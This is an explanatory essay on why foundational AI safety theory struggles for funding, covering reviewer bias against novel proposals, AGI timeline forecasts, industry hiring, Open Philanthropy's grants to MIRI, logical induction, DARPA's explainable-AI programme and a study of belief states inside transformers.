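Theory is hard to fund partly because funders often can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. Open Philanthropy admitted this in 2025 when it set a high bar for research on the nature of agency. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, explained a personal grant of $25,000 to PIBBSS, a smaller programme that brings experienced academics from other fields into AI safety. He wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. Funders in this position can pay for work they don't understand, rely on someone else's judgement, or choose something easier to assess.

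The best evidence about how experts judge unusual proposals comes from medicine. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school, for research on diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system. The competition drew 150 proposals, each by a single author. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, some of them specialists in the disease area, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Authors and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. The reviewers worked separately and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on disease care, patients or research, which produced 2,130 scores.

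To measure novelty, a professional librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals by the fraction of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64). This difference is about one standard deviation of the scores, which is large in a contest where only the top 12 proposals won a prize. But among conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

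This penalty could do lasting damage. According to earlier research cited in the study, scientists abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, along with the lines of research behind them. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help if they all tended to make the same mistake.

The experiment has important limits. The researchers could randomise who read each proposal, but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust statistically for topic, length, the author's record and other differences. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the scores. Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that the most novel proposals deserved their low scores, because nobody knows how good the proposals were. But they point out that if novel projects are riskier, reviewers might be expected to disagree about them more, and they found no sign of that.

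A proposal can also be foundational without being novel, such as a plan to study another network with standard interpretability tools. Applied proposals can be novel too, such as a strange new way to test for sabotage. The experiment therefore suggests that very unusual safety proposals get low scores, but it doesn't show that foundational ones do.

The study also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with about one point separating the closest and most distant pairings. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on novelty because the researchers assigned proposals at random. They attribute the lower scores to specialists noticing more flaws. If the same is true in AI safety, distance from the subject alone does not explain why the machine learning researchers who advised Open Philanthropy against agent foundations judged it harshly. But the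 study compared people within medicine, and the distance from machine learning to the philosophy of idealised agents is probably greater.

### Forecasts of early AGI

Funders have less reason to pay for slow research if they think the world will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Suppose a theory needs ten years to become useful, and a funder sees only a 20% chance that AGI will take longer than that. The theory then loses four-fifths of its value to that funder, while a one-year project loses very little. A good deal of theory about timing addresses whether the forecast justifies this discount.

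One donor, Kidd, has given some direct testimony that forecasts affect grants. He wrote that the research PIBBSS supports might be critical if AGI took longer to arrive than he expected, or if alignment turned out to be especially difficult, but he considered MATS's mixture of projects the better strategy overall. So he valued basic research partly in case he was wrong about AI, and his forecast made it seem less urgent. His testimony doesn't show how much money the same reasoning has moved across the field.

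### Working for an AI company

AI companies can influence research through access and hiring, without telling anyone what to conclude. They own the most capable models and the computing power needed to train and study them. Someone who wants to experiment on an unreleased model usually needs a job at the company or its permission, whereas someone writing proofs about idealised agents gains little from that access. Companies also hire for engineering skill, so the researchers who join are likely to have preferred experiments already. Once there, they work on problems that concern the company's own systems.

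Wentworth adds that companies may choose whichever theory of safety suits them. In his thinly disguised story, the head of an AI company wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other's view, read loosely, could allow racing. The company adopts the second view, and the version that spreads among its staff is more favorable to racing than the original. The story is plausible but invented, and showing that something like it happened would require evidence about actual hiring and research decisions.

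*The field factor*, a 2026 study of industry's contribution to scientific publishing, proposes a more general version of the argument. It hypothesizes that in fields where companies publish more, papers combine more closely related ideas, because industry draws academics away from curiosity-driven research and encourages secrecy. It also suggests that industry might widen the range of combinations people try, since applied problems often need several disciplines. A test of the first hypothesis in AI safety would have to account for the possibility that companies move into subjects that have already become more conventional.

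MATS uses the term "Connectors" for people who can link exploratory theory with experiments and who sometimes start new lines of research. Kidd reported that AI safety employers showed little demand for them, even though the few who succeed have an outsized influence on the field and usually build their own organisations. He was well placed to know, since MATS trains people for AI safety jobs and had recently published a post about what technical safety teams needed.

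Company employment can also push philanthropists in the other direction. If companies will pay for applied work anyway, a grant for more of it changes little, so a donor should look for research that no company wants. Kidd, for example, preferred MATS's portfolio to PIBBSS's when he considered each on its own, but he thought PIBBSS's strategy made a lot of sense given what MATS and the companies already covered.

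### Training programmes and academic careers

Most people learn to do research from someone who already does it, which tends to reproduce the field as it is. Kidd described how this works at MATS. The programme chose scholars to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their own research ideas, and its curriculum concentrated on scientific and engineering skills. It lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, while he thought a Connector would ideally need 12 to 24 months. He wasn't surprised that most scholars turned out to be what MATS calls "Iterators" rather than Connectors.

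Mentor matching could greatly strengthen the effect of selective renewal. Under the gentler rule above, foundational researchers make up 25% of an intake's survivors after three rounds. If those survivors become the mentors, and each new intake splits between subjects in the same proportion as its mentors, the foundational share of survivors would fall to about 10% in the next intake and about 3% in the one after. Each programme would be acting sensibly, since it would be avoiding admitting students whom no one could supervise.

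Real programmes are less lopsided than this. Kidd estimates that about half of the technical research MATS supported in 2024 was basic, although he counted evaluations, which are mostly applied, in that half. PIBBSS also lets mentors make the final choice of its summer fellows, according to a reply from its research director, Lucas Teixeira, but it took in far more theory than MATS did, because the outcome depends on which mentors a programme invites.

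Wentworth thinks the problem starts earlier, with recruitment. He thinks university clubs linked to effective altruism have filled the field with fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate. He bases this on his own experience of trying to train people. The reviewer who scored the post −4 says he is wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS scholars.

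Academic careers create a different pressure, because universities appoint and promote people largely for their publications. A young researcher therefore needs a question that will produce papers within a few years. This doesn't necessarily favour applied work, since mathematicians and philosophers regularly publish theory. The pressure is hardest on conceptual work that hasn't yet led to a theorem or an experiment, including much of early agent foundations. Much of that work appeared on forums, and appointments committees give forum posts little weight. In the discussion under Kidd's post, a researcher who led the PIBBSS fellowship in 2024 said that the lack of a venue devoted mainly to basic questions was one thing holding this research back. This, too, is one person's testimony, and he described himself as more optimistic about such research than most people.

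### Had the large funders moved away by 2024?

Kidd wrote in 2024 that the typical large funders of AI safety had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. He said mainstream funders had turned toward applied research, or toward basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations. He gave this as a reason his donation still mattered even though PIBBSS already had a large budget.

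Kidd knew the field's funders well, but he gave no figures, and he was making the case for a grant at the time. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, from the same year, reported a broader shift consistent with his account, a continuing move from technical work into AI governance. It noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommendation after four years of recommending technical safety, and that MIRI had become a policy organisation. It also described a turn the previous year from alignment to the control of untrusted systems. Theory was therefore competing for people with governance as well as with applied safety research.

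Later evidence supports Kidd's claim about agent foundations better than his claim about interpretability. The high bar that Open Philanthropy set in 2025 fits the first claim. But a third of the list in the same call for proposals covered model transparency, and by the end of the year nearly every funder was supporting some interpretability work. If the large funders had left interpretability in 2024, they soon came back. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's record grant to Resolution also funded alignment theory. Kidd may have described 2024 accurately, but the trend he saw did not last. Testing his account properly would require sorting the large funders' grants by subject for several years before 2024 and counting the theory proposals they rejected.

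The case of PIBBSS shows how hard it is to work out a motive, even when everyone involved is willing to explain. Kidd worried that the programme was drifting from its speculative research toward mainstream interpretability, which looked from the outside like a move to attract funding. He realised the change might bring in more money, but thought it would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas".

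Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had led it until that June, gave a different reason in her reply. She hadn't been entirely happy with the programme's concrete research results after its first two years. She said she had seen several intriguing theories come to nothing because they were never connected to experiments, which could have shown the researchers whether they were making progress and what to try next. She wanted ambitious theory to remain the core of the programme, with perhaps 10 to 15% of the fellows doing empirical machine learning, and said she would start to worry if that share went above 20%.

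Teixeira agreed about the need for quick feedback from existing AI systems, but Adam Scholl doubted that scientists such as Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on immediate feedback, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira said it would have, and that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances of their day. Both accepted that new sciences usually need some contact with evidence, but they differed over how soon it has to come and whether other scientists would recognise it as evidence at the time.

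## What happened when funders backed MIRI's foundational theory?

MIRI provides the best-documented case of a funder deciding whether to pay for foundational theory, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons and MIRI published its own verdict on some of the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided he was completely wrong about this. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, dates the turn to alignment to around 2003 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI then spent several years building communities concerned with existential risk, and did not make agent foundations its main work until 2013.

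### The 2016 review

In 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why he wouldn't recommend donating to it. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that works as a tool, giving people answers to act on, and one that pursues goals by itself.

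Karnofsky later took AI risk much more seriously. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that his views had shifted "fairly dramatically" on its importance and on how much metrics and "feedback loops" should count in judging an idea. But someone can accept that alignment is a serious problem and still doubt that MIRI's mathematics will solve it.

By 2016, Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy found the research unusually hard to judge, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, with a preference for work by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation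 to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

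One of the two questions they tried to answer was how relevant the agenda was to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The advisers generally didn't think that solving its problems would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The other question was how much progress MIRI had made. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

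MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence about its progress. Suppose a donor starts with even odds that MIRI has made real progress, and reviewers have a 95% chance of being unimpressed if it hasn't. If they also have an 80% chance of being unimpressed when it has, bad reviews should lower the donor's estimate only from 50% to 46%. If that 80% is instead 30%, the estimate should fall to 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the donor has to judge how well outsiders can recognise good work of this kind before deciding how much weight to give the reviews.

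The judgement about relevance has held up better. In the second post of *What just happened?*, Ngo accepts that the field is now much closer to building AGI and hasn't learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence. The advisers' condition therefore looks likely to be met, although Ngo thinks agent foundations can still help with the resulting systems.

### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave MIRI $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August of that year. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything included its uncertainty about the research, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the value of having some researchers who thought differently from everyone else. It noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to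 be the most optimistic about MIRI. It also thought MIRI would attract less money from traditional sources than other research it might support, which made a grant more valuable if the research turned out to be good.

This record partly contradicts the claim that funders avoided theory because of incentives. Open Philanthropy spent a great deal of time on the work, and its stated doubts were mainly about relevance and progress. But reputation affected the amount. Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The sum was similar to what it expected to offer higher-end academics. It also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. Open Philanthropy's own account therefore gives some support to Ngo's complaint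 that it matched its grants to conventional prestige, at least as an explanation of this grant's size.

### What logical induction proves

The result that later helped MIRI most was logical induction, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. The outside reviewers never saw it because it was still unpublished and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person. Garrabrant and his colleagues produced it on a budget of about $2 million a year, before Open Philanthropy's money could have affected the work.

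Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. The quadrillionth decimal digit of π is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it might sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. Logical induction is an account of what makes a long series of such guesses good.

The theory describes a market in mathematical statements. Each day, a computer program sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.10 represents a probability of 10%. A separate program gradually proves theorems, which settle some of the bets. The traders are programs too. Each has to compute its orders in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, and its orders have to vary continuously with the prices.

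A trader's net worth on a given day depends on which statements are true, so it is calculated for every list of true statements that fits what has been proved by that day. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Prices that no efficient trader can exploit form a logical inductor. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can generate such prices.

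In the simplest case, there is one statement and one trader. If there is a price at which the trader would neither buy nor sell, the program sets that price and the trader gains nothing. Otherwise, the trader must buy at every price or sell at every price, because its orders vary continuously with the price. The program then sets the price at $1 if the trader is buying, which is the most a share can be worth, or at $0 if it is selling, which is the least, so the trader still can't profit. With many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The program can only find them approximately, but it can keep the trader's possible gain below $1/2 on the first day and halve that limit each day after, so the total is never more than $1.

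The program deals with every efficient trader by combining them into a single fund. It adds one trader each day, caps each trader's losses at a fixed stake, and gives later traders smaller and smaller weights so that the fund's total stake stays finite. If any trader could win without limit, the fund would too. Since the fund can't gain more than $1, no trader can.

One surprising consequence is that the market can price true statements close to $1 long before anyone has proved them. Suppose a trader can quickly write down an endless series of true statements whose proofs take a very long time to find. The trader buys a share in the next statement if it costs less than $0.90, waits for the proof, and then buys again. (In the formal version, it phases its orders in smoothly around that price.) It never has more than $0.90 at risk and earns at least $0.10 each time, so 1,000 purchases earn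 at least $100. If low prices kept appearing forever, its winnings would have no limit, which the theorem rules out. Prices in the series must therefore eventually stay above roughly $0.90, and the same argument works for $0.99.

"Logical Induction" is a real advance on a hard problem, but it doesn't provide a way to train a neural network. Its guarantee has no deadline, so prices could be absurd for the first trillion days and still satisfy the definition. The program in the proof is also far too slow for practical use. The theorem concerns beliefs, while much of alignment concerns goals. Developers train a network by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors, and the theorem gives them no way to identify which adjustment would make the network a better or safer reasoner.

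A theory can be useful without providing a practical method. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared this kind of work to Bayesian probability, which helps researchers justify and improve practical methods that only approximate it. He argued that any system reasoning realistically about the world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so understanding it should help people understand how such a system thinks. That hope is reasonable, but someone has to work out how the idealized theory applies to neural networks.

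### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of this line of research, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design. He accepted much of the argument for it. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, developers might make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. He also thought basic science had an outstanding record of finding important truths that nobody could have predicted.

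But he couldn't find a case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. The closest theory was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, which he considered a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also worried that any approximation simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

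Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

A 10% chance of significantly helping with a problem this important is high, and Dewey said it made him "excited to support at least some" of the work, especially because few others would support it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep making progress and to find out whether the theory was more useful than it looked. He was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

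He gave two reasons for caution, both based on the theory's unpopularity. He took the lack of strong advocates among AI researchers as evidence that the theory was less promising. He also expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and an unpopular subject would attract fewer such people. This second reason would apply even if the research were excellent, so it is much closer than the first to the incentive that critics describe.

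Dewey knew that expert opinion could mislead him. He believed MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't apply the same explanation to the mathematics, partly because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and sometimes praised them. In his reply, Soares compared early design choices in AI to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws. If AI is like that, waiting for problems to appear in working systems could make them much harder to fix.

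### The larger grants

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI sooner than it had planned, giving it $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. Open Philanthropy said this was largely because a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field had written a very positive review of logical induction. It had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was as enthusiastic. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

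One review from the right person was enough to change the funder's mind, at least about the odds, so much depended on who happened to read the work. This suggests that MIRI could have gained a lot by getting its best result to qualified reviewers earlier.

A committee of people from the effective altruism movement set the size of the next two grants by combining its members' judgements. The grants were $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, so the large increase in 2020 didn't reflect any announced change in its view of the research. MIRI (2020) calculated that it would now receive $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. That was nearly three times the annual sum that Open Philanthropy had considered for maximal growth in 2016 and rejected. The 60% share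 also exceeded Open Philanthropy's usual ceiling of half an organisation's funding.

The four grants total $14.6 million. All but the first $500,000 came in 2017 or later, after MIRI had moved its main effort from agent foundations to what Bourgon calls an "engineering-heavy" set of research directions. The grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on either, and it continued some agent foundations work throughout. But Open Philanthropy never funded agent foundations on a large scale while that was MIRI's main work.

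### Was money the bottleneck?

MIRI's own figures suggest that money limited its growth in 2016 but not by 2020.

| Year | Money coming in | Spending | Plans and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.6 million | $1.65 million | Agent foundations is the main focus |
| 2016 | $1.6–2 million expected, plus $500,000 from Open Philanthropy | $1.8–2 million expected | Soares wants a budget of $3–4 million |
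| 2018 | $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, plus other donors | At least $2.5 million a year judged useful | Growth is one of two main goals |
| 2020 | About $6.4 million | Slightly above $7.4 million | About 30 staff at the start of the year |
| 2021 | No formal fundraiser the previous winter | $6–7.5 million planned | No effort to expand the agent foundations team |

At the time of the 2016 review, MIRI had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, or about 15 months of spending. Soares wanted two years of reserves and a budget large enough for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI was well short of this, and Open Philanthropy judged that the larger grant it decided against making would have closed much of the gap. Soares said MIRI would put any money beyond these targets into prizes for solving open technical questions.

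The 2017 grant only partly removed the constraint. It provided $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to use, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the money was conditional on other donors providing the rest. Those donors evidently gave generously, because MIRI credited the previous year's donors with letting it pursue its plans "aggressively" in 2018.

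If Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay $1.5 million in the summer of 2016 and paid the same again a year later, MIRI would have received $3 million from it by the end of 2017. It actually received $500,000 and then became entitled to $1.25 million a year from October 2017. If the first instalment arrived promptly, the shortfall was about $1.25 million, or ten months of work by the four to six extra researchers. That work might have produced another good theorem, but it is hard to believe it would have changed which kind of AI companies built.

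The refusal could have had a bigger effect if it discouraged other donors or kept talented people out of the field, and the budget figures don't measure either. More money might also have mattered more before 2013, though MIRI was then mainly building communities rather than doing full-time technical research.

In 2020, MIRI spent about four and a half times as much as in 2015. It spent roughly $1 million more than it took in that year, partly because the pandemic had forced it to relocate staff, but it felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the LessWrong version of its annual update, says "Our funding situation is good" just after reporting that its main research had failed.

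### The research that failed in 2020

The failed programme was the one MIRI had started in 2017. Its aim was foundational, but it wasn't the research Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares explaining that he had hoped to find practical new foundations for AI systems that people could align, without relying on the usual method of training networks by gradient descent. This was an attempt at steering in the full sense, since success would have given developers a different kind of system to build.

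Soares said the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't blame a lack of money, but he didn't know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried it out, in the difficulty of the subject or in the underlying theory. He also thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, so it was better to give up and look for something else.

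Outsiders can't check this account, because MIRI kept most of the work private. A company or university group might have spotted a mistake, or found a use for something MIRI considered a dead end. Outsiders also can't tell how close the project came to working, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether a different group would have succeeded.

MIRI did publish other theory that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a way to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of the year, but warned that its public research was not representative of all its research. Neither had yet led to a method developers could use to make a trained network safer.

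### The turn to policy

For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and supported its existing research on a smaller scale. Bourgon then announced in his update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement. Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and the public and politicians had responded better than expected to warnings about extinction.

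Expectations about timing also mattered. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when AGI would arrive, and the median was nine years away. Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment with their present abilities, and that humanity should first find ways to make people smarter. Few donors would have guessed in 2016 that the leaders of agent foundations would come to this view, and it is hard to see how a larger budget would have prevented it.

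Some people close to MIRI disagreed. In a note attached to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more experimental work and theory that could support safety standards. A commenter on the update thought that alignment might be solvable within ten years, and estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to it. The commenter considered their failure poor evidence that the problem was hopeless, because many of them had similar assumptions.

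MIRI's change of direction may have hurt theorists elsewhere. One later forum commenter said that because MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, some people took its retreat as proof that the whole approach was doomed. MIRI wasn't short of money at the time; a summary posted under *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) puts its reserves at about two years of spending.

### Ngo and Wei Dai on the missing money

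Ngo's 2026 retrospective reopened the question of whether Open Philanthropy should have given MIRI more. Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI's strategy for years, replied that Ngo had left out MIRI's mistakes. MIRI had planned for a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, to build a "Friendly AI" that would improve itself until it was extremely powerful. Dai argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded an attempt at this.

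Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had that plan in 2016. Dai pointed to its stated plan from around 2013 and said he couldn't remember MIRI clearly retracting it until much later. He also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him it was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out a single "pivotal act" to make the world safer. In his second post, Ngo seems to accept the main point, writing that MIRI had tried to use agent foundations to justify building AGI itself.

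They disagree mainly about what would have happened next. Ngo stressed that solving agent foundations was the first step of the plan. If MIRI never solved it, the plan would have "failed gracefully", because nobody would have spent huge amounts of computing power on systems they didn't understand. If MIRI did solve it, people would have understood agency much better, and MIRI would have been less confused about strategy before it had to decide whether to build anything.

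MIRI's experience between 2017 and 2020 gives Ngo some support. MIRI had much more money, tried to find new foundations for AI, decided that it was failing, and stopped. As far as anyone outside knows, it didn't build anything dangerous. But this only shows that the plan could fail safely when the theory made little progress. Dai's objection would have more force if the theory had partly worked, well enough for a small team to build a powerful agent but not well enough for them to notice a mistake in its goals. Whether MIRI would have stopped at that point depends on its leaders' judgement, which Dai doubted.

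Yudkowsky himself put great weight on that judgement. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes Yudkowsky writing in 2017 that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". More money for MIRI would therefore have funded more research directed by the same two people, both of whom later gave up on the programme.

Other commenters disagreed about the value of MIRI's work. One had the impression that little had come out of agent foundations, and thought this should count when estimating what more money would have achieved. Another responded to general scepticism about theories of intelligence by saying that only a few academics and MIRI had come close to seriously trying to develop one, while deep learning had received enormous effort. A third defended MIRI on the grounds that its attempt hadn't made the world significantly more dangerous,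 whereas some people thought Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was $30 million, about twice the total of its four grants to MIRI.

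## What has later foundational research delivered?

MIRI's theory hasn't changed how anyone trains a neural network, but MIRI was one organisation with an unusual plan. Governments, companies and small donors have funded other attempts to understand how AI systems work, and several led to testable predictions.

### DARPA pays for explanations

One early public attempt came from DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited proposals that August, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software. DARPA picked 11 teams to build systems that could explain their decisions and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation.

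DARPA paid the teams through separate contracts. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the 11 development teams, had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports $808,450 for work on theories of explanation. If the other ten development teams each received $4 million to $8 million, the programme cost roughly $50 million to $90 million. That range is a guess, but Charles River's contract alone was worth more than half the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI.

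Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe three strategies for making AI systems explainable. (Gunning managed the programme and Aha led its evaluation team.) The first was to change a neural network or its training to make its internal parts easier to interpret. The second was to use more structured models, such as lists of rules. The third was to treat the system as a black box and fit a simpler model that approximates how its outputs respond to different inputs.

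Some of the teams did work that closely resembles today's interpretability research. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could explain that it had labelled an object a bicycle because the object had both. Charles River's team looked inside networks for concepts a person had chosen, ran experiments with and without them, and built a causal model of how they affected the output.

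But DARPA mainly wanted to help the people who would use these systems, such as an analyst sorting through video or an operator directing a drone. The teams therefore compared users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none, as well as users of an ordinary system that couldn't produce explanations. They measured how satisfied users were, how well they could predict what the system would do, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

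This is a reasonable test of a product, but a false explanation can pass it. DARPA considered training a second network to generate explanations without identifying what the first network's features meant. A user might find such an explanation helpful even if it had little to do with how the first network reached its decision. Much of XAI was therefore applied research, though the psychology and some of the work on network internals were foundational.

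DARPA's main assumption was that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional", which doesn't plot any measurements. The programme hoped to find methods that were both accurate and explainable. A year in, some teams reported encouraging results. Rutgers found that showing people well-chosen examples helped them reason more accurately about how a model would classify unfamiliar images.

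Later results were more mixed. Oregon State's team compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation and found that none was clearly best, although a structured procedure for reviewing an AI's decisions helped people find flaws in its reasoning. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's leaders reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that no single kind of explanation suited everyone.

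Little of this carried over directly to large language models. The teams had mostly worked on questions about images, simulated driving and games such as StarCraft II. Gunning told TechTalks, in *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), that deep learning had come to dominate the field since the programme began. A map of the pixels that led a network to label a picture as a cat is much less useful for explaining a system that writes long answers or works on a program for an hour. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* promised a library of software for future developers, and XAITK makes that software available. But there is no well-documented case of a company building a large language model differently because of XAI.

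### A prediction about the inside of a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) came from a much smaller project and was a sharper test of theory. The researchers started from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. They used it to predict a pattern inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Shai worked with Simplex, a small research group, and with PIBBSS, whose research director, Lucas Teixeira, was a co-author. So the work came partly from the kind of speculative programme that Kidd said he didn't know how to evaluate.

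Transformers learn by predicting the next token in a sequence. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. Shai and colleagues generated their sequences from processes with hidden states, so they knew exactly what produced each token. One simple process repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states: about to emit the 0, the 1, or the random digit.

Someone who knows the rule but not where the sequence started has to work out the current state from the digits. Before seeing any, they should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first possibility is twice as likely, so there is a 2/3 chance that the next digit is random and a 1/3 chance that it is the fixed 0.

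The general rule is the same. For each possible new state, the observer adds up the probabilities of every way to reach it that emits the digit they saw, then divides by the total probability of that digit. The resulting set of probabilities is called a belief state.

| Digits seen | About to emit the fixed 0 | About to emit the fixed 1 | About to emit the random digit | Chance the next digit is 0 | Chance the one after is 0 |
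|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The last two rows show why a good predictor has to store more than its next prediction. In both, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the chances for the digit after that are very different. A network that treated them the same would lose accuracy one step later.

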